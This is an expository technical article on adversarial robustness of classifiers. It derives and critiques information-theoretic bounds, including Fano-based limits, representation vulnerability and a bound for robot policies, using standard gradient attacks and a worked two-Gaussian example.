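# Information-theoretic bounds on adversarial robustness and certified accuracy

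## Adversarial risk, certified accuracy and measures of information

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The standard examples are images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave to a photograph by changing pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, showed the same weakness in newer systems by using a gradient attack to lower the accuracy of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models that answer questions about pictures.

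Many defenses that seemed sound have failed against later attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then designed attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Withstanding known attacks therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, but a mathematical bound can. Researchers have derived such bounds from information theory, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another, and from related measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Some bounds prove that a certain rate of error under attack is unavoidable, and others prove that no attack can succeed on a given input.

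### Four accuracies and their order

Let x be an input with true label y, drawn at random from some distribution, and let f be a classifier. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to x, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate; the ℓ2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length. Adversarial risk, as Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, define it, is

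AdvRisk(f, ε) = Pr[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y ].

The attacker may also leave x unchanged, so adversarial risk includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes and equals the clean error at ε = 0. The rest comes from inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, write this decomposition as robust error = natural error + boundary error.

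Robust accuracy is one minus adversarial risk. It is hard to compute because it requires ruling out an error at every point within the budget, which is an NP-complete problem for ordinary neural networks. Evaluators therefore bound it from above with attacked accuracy and from below with certified accuracy. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right and that also have a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction.

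The order of the three follows from set inclusion. If an input counts toward certified accuracy, the classifier labels it correctly and no permitted change alters that label, so the input counts toward robust accuracy too. If it counts toward robust accuracy, no permitted change causes an error, and so neither does the one change that the attack happened to pick. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

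Practitioners check their proofs and code by confirming that accuracy under attack is no lower than certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) confirms that its accuracy under attack exceeds its certified accuracy at every budget. The check is informative only if both figures use the same inputs, norm and budget. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the attack budget is measured in ℓ∞, while the certificate uses the same number as an ℓ2 radius. In 100 dimensions, changing every coordinate by 0.1 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1, ten times the radius of an ℓ2 certificate of 0.1. The attack figure also leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack, while the certified figure counts them as failures. The paper rightly describes the comparison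 as only a consistency check.

All three numbers can be computed for small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) encodes each network as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for every unit that might switch on or off within the budget. A solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The table converts the paper's error rates into accuracies for one small convolutional architecture, trained separately for each ℓ∞ budget on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attack is PGD, defined below, and the certificates come from an earlier method based on linear programming.

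| Budget | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Robust accuracy (exact) | Certified accuracy (earlier method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At the smallest budget, the bounds from the attack and the certificate are nearly equal. At the largest, they are 23 percentage points apart, because the attack misses adversarial examples for nearly 10% of the digits and the earlier method fails to certify 13.5% that are safe. The exact solver was also tested on another MNIST network, which had only 500 hidden units but whose training suited a different verifier. It ran out of time on many inputs and could only bound the adversarial risk between 14.36% and 30.81%.

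Much of the literature uses "robust accuracy" to mean attacked accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) follows this convention, reporting a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the most robust model on one public leaderboard. Both figures are for CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The second figure is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. The true robust accuracy is at most 75.28%, but how far below is unknown.

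### Three gradient attacks

The attacks that recur in this literature all use gradients. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on an input x with true label y. The loss is large when the network gives y little weight. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attacker holds θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

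x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Every coordinate moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss according to the gradient at x.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ].

Here Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it, and the attack recomputes the gradient at every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the attack from a random point within the budget. They also train on the attack's output, a method called adversarial training, which amounts to choosing θ to minimize the average of the worst loss within the budget.

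The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around. It fixes the error the attacker wants and searches for the smallest change that produces it:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before conversion into probabilities, and t is the attacker's target label. The penalty g is zero once the score for t is at least as high as the score for every other class. The constant c weights the attack's success against the size of the perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c at which the attack still works. The attack gives a distance for each input and target label. The attacked accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and whose smallest distance across target labels exceeds ε.

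### Two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions

All of these quantities are computable by hand in a small example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input x has 100 independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0.2y and variance 1. This distribution belongs to a family that *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses to study robust learning. The classifier returns the sign of s, the sum of the coordinates.

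A single coordinate predicts the label poorly, with its sign disagreeing with the label 42% of the time. The sum is much more accurate because the signal grows faster than the noise as coordinates are added. Given y, the sum has mean 20y and standard deviation 10, so the classifier errs when a normal variable falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. The clean error is therefore Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

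Now attack it with FGSM. Any sensible loss falls as y·s rises, so its gradient has the same sign, −y, in every coordinate. FGSM shifts each coordinate by ε against the label, and y·s drops by 100ε. The error becomes Φ(−2 + 10ε):

- ε = 0.1 gives Φ(−1) = 15.9%;
- ε = 0.2 gives Φ(0) = 50%;
- ε = 0.3 gives Φ(1) = 84.1%.

A shift of 0.1 is a tenth of a coordinate's natural spread, so it would be very hard to spot in any single coordinate. The damage comes from a hundred small shifts that all point the same way. Random shifts of +0.1 or −0.1 mostly cancel and leave the error at 2.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that noise in general doesn't change a fixed weighted sum on average.

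FGSM is also the best possible attack here. If no coordinate can move by more than ε, the sum cannot move by more than 100ε, and FGSM moves it by exactly that much. For a general linear classifier, the score can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and FGSM again attains this limit. The 84.1% accuracy under FGSM at budget 0.1 is therefore the robust accuracy. The 15.9% risk consists of 2.3% natural error and 13.6% boundary error. On real data, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%, and no attack with that budget could have raised it further.

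The Carlini-Wagner attack finds its own optimum just as surely. Take an input that the classifier gets right, with margin m = y·s > 0, and let the gap between the two class scores be s. The shortest change that brings the sum to zero spreads the work evenly: each coordinate moves by m/100, for a total ℓ2 length of m/10. If the attack moves every coordinate by t against the label, its objective is

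100t² + c · max(m − 100t, 0).

For c below m/50, the minimum is at t = c/2, and the attack stops short of the boundary. For any larger c, it is at t = m/100, the shortest change that reaches the boundary, where the two classes tie and any further push produces the error. At the center of a class m is 20, so any c of at least 0.4 gives shifts of 0.2 and a distance of 2. The full objective in 100 dimensions is convex, so every local minimum is global. Over the whole distribution, the error at ℓ2 budget r is Φ(r − 2). At r = 1 this is 15.9% again, because a hundred shifts of 0.1 have an ℓ2 length of 1.

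A correct prediction is provably stable under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 whenever |s| exceeds 10, so certified, robust and attacked accuracy all equal 84.1%. For the same classifier, these values differ if the attack is weak or the proof is loose. Using random shifts as the attack gives an attacked accuracy of 97.7%, while a proof that allows the sum to move by 15 instead of 10 gives a certified accuracy of Φ(0.5) = 69.1%.

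Neural networks lose this exactness because the gradient at x describes the network only near x. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against several attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD, 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and 46.8% under a 30-step attack on the Carlini-Wagner loss. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

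Measuring how far the Carlini-Wagner attack falls short requires computing the true minimum distance to an adversarial example. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, using a formal verifier to search for the closest adversarial example for each of the nine wrong labels on ten images. The verifier finished 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches, so the gap is unknown for the other 52. On the finished searches, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, an average improvement of 11.6%. The attack was fairly close on average, but in many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller because gradient descent had moved toward a worse local minimum.

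### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The entropy of a label Y measures how uncertain it is: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 has entropy ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which a second variable Z removes:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) = Σ p(y, z) ln[ p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)) ].

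It is zero when Y and Z are independent and cannot exceed H(Y).

Two further quantities, total variation distance and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compare distributions P and Q. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q), with the average taken under P. It has no upper limit and generally changes if P and Q are swapped. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) minimize a KL divergence during training to pull one network's predictions under attack toward those of an adversarially trained teacher.

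We can compute all of these measures for the two-Gaussian example. After FGSM with budget 0.1, the prediction matches the label with probability 0.841 and differs from it with probability 0.159. Knowing the prediction reduces the label's entropy from 0.693 to 0.437 nats, so the mutual information is 0.256 nats. Let P be the distribution of predictions when the label is +1, and Q the distribution when it is −1. Their total variation distance is 0.841 − 0.159 = 0.683 (computed before rounding), and their KL divergence is 0.683 × ln(0.841/0.159) = 1.14 nats.

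| FGSM budget | Error | Mutual information (nats) | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.585 | 0.954 | 3.59 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.256 | 0.683 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 84.1% | 0.256 | 0.683 | 1.14 |

The data-processing inequality connects these measures to classifiers. If a computation turns X into Z without further access to Y, then I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X). Likewise, if two distributions pass through the same computation, neither their total variation distance nor their KL divergence can grow. In the example, the KL divergence between the two classes is 100 × 0.4²/2 = 8 nats for the full 100-dimensional input. It is still 8 nats after the classifier adds the coordinates, and it falls to 3.59 nats when the classifier keeps only the sign of the sum. Because no network, whatever its size or design, can add information about the label, an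 information-theoretic bound can apply to every classifier at once.

The last row of the table shows that at budget 0.3 the classifier is wrong 84.1% of the time, yet its predictions carry as much information about the label as they did at budget 0.1. This is possible because reliably wrong predictions are as informative as reliably right ones. The information can increase again because FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction. The attacked input therefore depends on y as well as on x, so the data-processing inequality does not limit how much it reveals about y. A proof that applies the inequality to attacked inputs must first account for this dependence.

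### Three jobs for a bound

An accuracy limit is an upper bound on the robust accuracy of every classifier in some class. Schmidt and colleagues prove one for learning from n labeled samples of a d-dimensional Gaussian model with unknown class means. If n is at most a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 under ℓ∞ attacks of size ε, which for large d is no better than guessing. In nearly the same setting, a single sample is enough to reach a clean error of 1%. The high robust error comes from the small amount of data, so a better training method would not help. Zhu and colleagues cover a narrower class, all classifiers built on one fixed representation of the input. An accuracy limit of 100% is vacuous because it excludes nothing.

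A certificate does a different job. It concerns one classifier at one input, and it amounts to showing that

min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of minᵢ≠ᵧ [ f(x′)ᵧ − f(x′)ᵢ ] > 0,

where f(x′)ᵢ is the score for class i. In words, the true class keeps its lead everywhere within the budget. Since the exact minimum is so expensive, most methods compute something that is certainly no larger. Interval bound propagation, which Melis and colleagues use, starts from the lowest and highest value each coordinate can take and carries such a pair through every layer. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), an input counts as certified only when the lower bounds on its lead over all the other classes are positive. For the sum classifier, the interval is s − 100ε to s + 100ε, which is exact. In a deep network, the method treats the units of a layer as if they could all reach their extremes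 together, so the final interval includes outputs that no real input produces. A safe input may then fail to get its certificate. Randomized smoothing avoids the layers altogether and certifies a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

Certificates for the training inputs say nothing about inputs the network has yet to meet, and the difference can be huge. Schmidt and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network that fit its whole training set even under attack but kept only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. The third job of a bound is to carry robustness over from training data to new data. Bertolace and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every classifier h in a suitable class satisfies

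robust error ≤ (average of max(0, 2 − y·h(x)/ζ) over the training data) + (2/ζ) · R + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

Here ζ is the most that the attacker can change the score h(x), and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. The last term is only 0.012 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The first term stands in for the robust error. It is an average penalty over the training inputs, where the penalty is at least 1 for every input that the attacker could flip and is also positive for many inputs that are safe. In the two-Gaussian example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, ζ is 10 and the average penalty is 0.399. Even with unlimited data, this bound would therefore guarantee only that the error under attack stays below 39.9%, while the classifier's true error under attack is 15.9%.

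## Limits from mutual information and Fano's inequality

A prediction that carries little information about the label must often be wrong. Fano's inequality turns this into a lower bound on the error rate. When the prediction is made from an attacked input, the bound limits the accuracy a classifier can achieve under that attack.

### From information to error

Let Y be one of K classes, Ŷ a prediction of it, and p the probability that Ŷ is wrong. Someone who has seen Ŷ could learn Y in two steps. They first find out whether the prediction is wrong, which supplies at most h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) nats. If it is wrong, which happens with probability p, they then find out which of the other K − 1 classes is right, which supplies at most ln(K − 1) nats. The uncertainty that remained after seeing Ŷ cannot have exceeded the total:

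H(Y | Ŷ) ≤ h(p) + p ln(K − 1).

*An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility* (2020) starts from this exact form to study attacks that try to tell whether a record was in a network's training data. If all K classes are equally likely, the left side equals ln K − I(Y; Ŷ), so low information forces p up. Most papers on robustness use a simpler version. It replaces h(p) with its largest possible value, ln 2, and ln(K − 1) with ln K, which gives

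p ≥ 1 − (I(Y; Ŷ) + ln 2) / ln K.

The corresponding accuracy limit is (I + ln 2) / ln K. Some of it is lost to the simplification, as these values for ten classes show:

| Information (nats) | Limit, simplified form | Limit, exact form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.50 | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| 1.08 | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| 1.25 | 84.4% | 76.8% |
| 1.61 | 100% | 86.5% |
| 1.75 | vacuous | 89.8% |

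With ten classes, the simplified limit can never fall below ln 2 / ln 10 = 30.1%, even for a prediction that is independent of the label and right 10% of the time. With two classes, the limit is 1 + I / ln 2, which is never below 1 and so always vacuous. The exact form has neither problem. In the two-Gaussian example, FGSM with budget 0.1 left 0.256 nats of mutual information between label and prediction. The exact form then gives h(p) ≥ 0.437, so p ≥ 15.9%, which is the true error. Solving it for p takes a few lines of code. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) does this to bound what an attacker can infer about training data, and dismisses an earlier closed-form bound as too loose for practical use.

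### Representation vulnerability

Zhu and colleagues split a classifier into a representation g, which turns the input into features, and a downstream classifier h, which turns the features into a label. They ask how robust the best h is for a fixed g.

The attacker in this model acts on the whole distribution of inputs. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest r that lets one be turned into the other without moving any point by more than r. The ball of radius ε around the input distribution therefore contains exactly the distributions that an attacker with budget ε can produce. Other Wasserstein distances limit only an average of the movement, so they would let the attacker push a few inputs very far. For a classifier f, adversarial risk equals the highest error rate Pr[f(X′) ≠ Y] over attacked inputs X′ whose distribution lies in this ball. The attacker reaches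 this rate by moving every vulnerable input across the decision boundary and leaving the others alone.

Representation vulnerability is the most information about the input that such an attacker can remove from the features:

RV(g, ε) = max over X′ in the ball of [ I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) ].

What survives is the worst-case information, I_worst = I(X; g(X)) − RV(g, ε). The theorem states that for K equally likely classes and every downstream classifier h,

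AdvRisk(h∘g, ε) ≥ 1 − (I_worst + ln 2) / ln K.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any X′ in the ball, the adversarial risk is at least the error rate on X′. Fano's inequality bounds that error rate from below in terms of I(Y; h(g(X′))), which is at most I(X′; g(X′)) by the data-processing inequality. The attacker then picks the X′ that minimizes I(X′; g(X′)), which gives the strongest bound.

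The paper models the attack as a Markov chain Y → X → X′, which excludes attacks that use the true label, such as FGSM. The theorem still holds for these attacks because it requires only that the features be computed from X′ without further access to Y, which is true however the attacker chooses X′.

A greater weakness is that the bound counts all information about the input, most of which may be unrelated to the label. In the two-Gaussian example, let the representation be the sign of the sum, which carries ln 2 = 0.693 nats about the input. To reduce this information, an attacker with budget 0.1 pushes every input in the same direction, whatever its class. Positive signs then make up 57.9% of the total instead of 50%, and the information drops to 0.681 nats. The representation vulnerability is therefore only 0.012 nats, although the adversarial risk at this budget is 15.9%, up from a clean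 error of 2.3%. With 0.681 nats, even the exact form of Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the error of only 0.17%, compared with 15.9% when it is applied to the 0.256 nats that the sign retains about the label.

For pairs of Gaussian classes like these, Zhu and colleagues also prove that vulnerability rises with the gap G between adversarial risk and clean error. The vulnerability lies between ln 2 − h(½ − G/2) and ln 2 − h(½ − G), though the paper prints these bounds in reverse order. Here G is 0.136, so the bounds are 0.009 and 0.037 nats, and the vulnerability of 0.012 nats falls between them.

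### The CIFAR-10 estimates

To test the theorem on real networks, Zhu and colleagues used the logit layer (the ten raw class scores) as the representation. They tested standard and adversarially trained versions of several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used seven-step PGD both to search for the worst-case distribution and to measure accuracy under attack.

They estimated information with MINE, a neural estimator. It trains a second network, the critic T, to score true pairs of input and features above mismatched ones, and returns

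average of T over true pairs − ln( average of exp(T) over mismatched pairs ).

Apart from sampling error, this quantity is at most the true mutual information for every critic, so training the critic raises the estimate toward the true value. To estimate the worst case, the algorithm alternates between PGD steps that change the images to lower the estimate and training steps that change the critic to raise it.

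The highest estimate of worst-case information was 1.08 nats, for an adversarially trained DenseNet121, which gives an accuracy limit of (1.08 + 0.693) / 2.303 = 77.0%. Across the adversarially trained models, the limits were about 75% and accuracy under attack was about 50%. For standard models, both the estimated worst-case information and accuracy under attack were close to zero, and the limits were around 30%, the lowest value the formula can give with ten classes.

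The 25-point gap is large, although Zhu and colleagues call the bound reasonably tight. The attack had already shown that these particular networks are at most about 50% robust, so the bound could add information only about other classifiers built on the same logits.

The same paper trains representations to keep their worst-case information high. The encoder sees no labels during training, and a small two-layer classifier then learns to label its 64 output features. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

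| Goal in training the representation | Training of the downstream classifier | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ordinary information | Standard | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| High ordinary information | Adversarial | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| High worst-case information | Standard | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| High worst-case information | Adversarial | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Correct labels under attack (whole network) | Adversarial | 70.7% | 40.5% |

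Adversarially training only the classifier, on top of a fragile representation, halved clean accuracy and still left attacked accuracy at 15.1%. Training the representation for worst-case information doubled that figure. On MNIST, this method fell much further behind ordinary adversarial training, with 60.6% attacked accuracy against 95.7%. These results support using the estimate as a training signal, but whether 77.0% is a true limit depends on whether the estimate of 1.08 nats is accurate.

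### Infinite information and finite estimates

For a deterministic network with continuous inputs and outputs, I(X; g(X)) is infinite. If we divide the range of outputs into n cells of equal probability, the input determines the cell exactly, so the information is at least ln n for any n. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for deep networks in general. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) attributes it to a network's ability to store details of the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its outputs, even when later layers have fewer units.

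Digital images are discrete, which makes the information finite, as *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) points out, but it is still far too large for the theorem to give a useful limit. If no two images produce identical logits, the logits identify the image, and the information equals the entropy of the images. For a random draw from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that is ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats, and the simplified limit becomes vacuous at 1.61 nats. The estimates for unattacked images were at most 1.25 nats for standard models and 1.75 nats for adversarially trained ones.

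An attacker can reduce the true information by making different images produce exactly the same logits. If the true worst case were 1.08 nats, the logits of all attacked images would have the entropy of only about three equally likely vectors, since e^1.08 ≈ 2.9. Lowering a critic's score doesn't require identical logits. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) reports that estimates in deterministic networks often reflect geometry as measured by the chosen estimator. On that reading, the CIFAR-10 numbers measure the distance between logits that the critic can detect, and Fano's inequality gives no limit from such a measure. The numbers can still track robustness, and Zhu and colleagues found that models with lower estimated vulnerability lost less accuracy under attack.

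The paper's clean accuracies confirm that the estimates are too low. Fano's inequality can be used to derive a lower bound on information from accuracy. *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (2016) discusses this use of classification results for comparing studies of the brain. The smallest standard network reached 86.3% clean accuracy, so its logits must carry at least 1.60 nats of information about the label and at least as much about the input. The estimates for standard models never exceeded 1.25 nats, which would cap clean accuracy at 84.4% under the simplified form of the inequality and 76.8% under the exact form.

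The limit rises with the information, so underestimating the information gives a limit that is too low, which a classifier might exceed. The search for the worst case can err in both directions. PGD may miss the most damaging distribution, which leaves the information too high and the limit safe but loose. In the final evaluation, however, the algorithm freezes the critic and runs PGD against it. The images may then fool the critic without losing information, which lowers the limit. The simplified form of Fano's inequality and the use of input information instead of label information both raise it. Because there are errors in both directions, 77.0% is an estimate of a limit, and its distance from a proven one is unknown.

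More data raises the provable lower bound on mutual information only slowly. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution cannot exceed a constant multiple of ln N when computed from N samples. The argument resembles the birthday problem. If N draws contain no repeats, they could have come from an enormous set of values or from one with only about N² members, so the sample is not enough to prove that the entropy is much above 2 ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a related ceiling for the KL divergence, ln n for n samples from each distribution. Under that ceiling, proving 20 nats of information would take about e²⁰, or 485 million, samples.

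An accuracy limit requires an upper bound on mutual information, which is even harder to get from samples because inputs too rare to appear in the data can carry a great deal of information. MINE estimates a lower bound, so a low estimate does not rule out a high true value.

Newer estimators avoid the exponential scaling by assuming structure. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, model the two variables separately and use a simple model for the dependence between them. They note that estimators that learn to distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones, such as MINE, struggle when mutual information or dimension is high. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds neural estimators reliable when the dependence has few dimensions, the critic can represent it and there are enough data. Its method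 worked on 784-pixel images with about 10,000 samples and mutual information up to about 10 bits, or 7 nats. Ten logits have few dimensions, but they are a deterministic function of the input, so their true mutual information with it lies outside that range.

The calculation can be made sound by using a coarse representation, such as a g that returns only the predicted class. Then I(X′; g(X′)) is the entropy of ten class frequencies, which can be estimated well from 10,000 images, and any attack, however weak, gives a valid upper bound on the worst case. However, the resulting limit applies only to classifiers that relabel the outputs of one network.

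### Why a high limit certifies nothing

The theorem gives a lower bound on adversarial risk. If the bound is 23%, the risk is at least 23% but could be 90%. If the bound is lowered to zero, the theorem allows any level of risk, low or high.

Papers that build on the theorem have blurred this point. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem and adds that a smaller vulnerability implies a smaller lower bound on risk, "which means better adversarial robustness". *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022) applies the same argument to graph neural networks and presents a tighter lower bound on the risk as part of a proof that its training objective benefits downstream robustness. Neither inference is valid, although the training methods may still work.

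A counterexample shows this gap. Suppose each image contains a digit and, in its background, a serial number from 1 to 1,000 that is independent of the digit and too prominent for the attacker to alter, and suppose the representation returns only the serial number. No attack changes the representation, so its vulnerability is zero and the worst-case information is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, which makes the theorem's limit vacuous. But every classifier built on this representation identifies the digit only 10% of the time, with or without an attack. A certificate would have to show that the features keep the right information and that h uses it correctly at every point within the budget.

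### An attacker who minimizes information about the label

The serial number would not help against a bound on label information. Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, study an attacker who targets that quantity directly, with no particular classifier in view. Nature draws a label or other quantity of interest U and produces data X from it. The attacker sees both and adds a perturbation E to

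minimize I(U; X + E) subject to E[‖E‖²] ≤ D,

where the E before the bracket denotes an average. The problem is convex, which makes the optimal attack easier to compute. Success hurts every possible classifier at once, which would explain attacks that transfer from one network to another.

In the simplest case U is normal with variance a², and X = U + W, where W is independent normal noise with variance σ². Yi and colleagues prove that the best E is jointly normal with U and W. The attacker has only two numbers to choose: x, the covariance of E with the signal U, and y, its covariance with the noise W. The information that remains is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), with

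ρ² = (a² + x)² / [ a² (a² + σ² + D + 2x + 2y) ] and x²/a² + y²/σ² ≤ D.

When a² = σ² = 1, X carries 0.347 nats of information about U before the attack. With attack power D = 0.25, adding independent noise would leave 0.294 nats, while the optimal attack leaves 0.093 nats. The optimal attack uses about 83% of its power to cancel the signal and the rest to amplify the existing noise. Removing all the information requires D = a², which is enough power to subtract the signal completely.

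Such a minimum can be used directly in Fano's inequality if U is a class label, but the constraint on the attacker differs from the one in the definition of adversarial risk. D limits only the average distortion, so the attacker may change some inputs a great deal and others not at all. Every attack that keeps each perturbation within an ℓ2 length of ε also satisfies the average constraint with D = ε², but many other attacks satisfy only the average constraint. The minimum information is therefore at least as low as a per-input attacker could achieve, and the resulting accuracy limit may be lower than the true limit against that attacker.

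Yi and colleagues also find that redundancy protects information. When the data consist of n random linear measurements of 50 independent signals and D is fixed at 2.5, increasing n from 5 to 45 raises the surviving information from about 6 to about 120. They take this as support for their "feature compression" hypothesis that networks are fragile because they rely on a few features and ignore redundant ones.

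The result depends on how the attacker's budget grows with the number of coordinates, d. In the two-Gaussian example, shifting every coordinate by 0.2 against the label makes the two classes identical for any d. The ℓ2 length of this shift is 0.2√d, which is 2 in 100 dimensions and 4 in 400. Adding coordinates therefore helps against an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget, but not against one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

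### A bound for robot policies

The most recent bound of this family concerns vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movement. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, writes A* for the action an expert would take, A for the model's action on the clean image X, and Ã for its action on the attacked image X̃ = X + δ. Capability is I(A*; A). Robustness is I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ), where the subtraction penalizes a model that merely copies the perturbation into its actions. The theorem is

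I(A*; A) + I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ) ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃).

It assumes that actions are discrete or have been rounded, and that the model computes Ã from the attacked image alone, with any internal randomness independent of everything else. The proof also uses the facts that capability is at most the entropy of the expert's action and that the subtracted term is never negative. By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information between the two actions is at most the mutual information between the two images.

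The inequality adds separate upper bounds on capability and robustness, and nothing in the proof prevents a model from reaching both. It therefore does not imply Tai's interpretation that the sum is a fixed budget within which a model must trade capability for robustness. Tai's achievability result shows that when the expert's action is the observation itself and the perturbation is independent noise, a model that copies its input reaches both bounds.

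In the main experiment, Tai attacked OpenVLA-7B, an open model, on four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The attacks used ten-step PGD, ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and three random seeds, for 48 combinations. Capability ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 nats and robustness from 0.9 to 1.5, while the right side of the inequality averaged between 2,914 and 5,996 nats depending on the budget. Tai reports zero violations, but none was possible because the left side could not exceed about 47 nats. The measured entropy of the expert's actions was at most 27.4 nats, and the robustness estimate sorted each of seven action coordinates into 16 bins, which caps it at 7 ln 16 = 19.4 nats.

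Using the outputs of the model's image encoder instead of the images reduces the information term on the right side to between 39 and 227 nats. With the entropy of the expert's actions added, the right side is still above 60.

The estimate of I(X; X̃) also uses the formula for a channel with Gaussian noise independent of the image, whereas PGD computes its perturbation from the image. The true value can be much larger, which would loosen the bound further.

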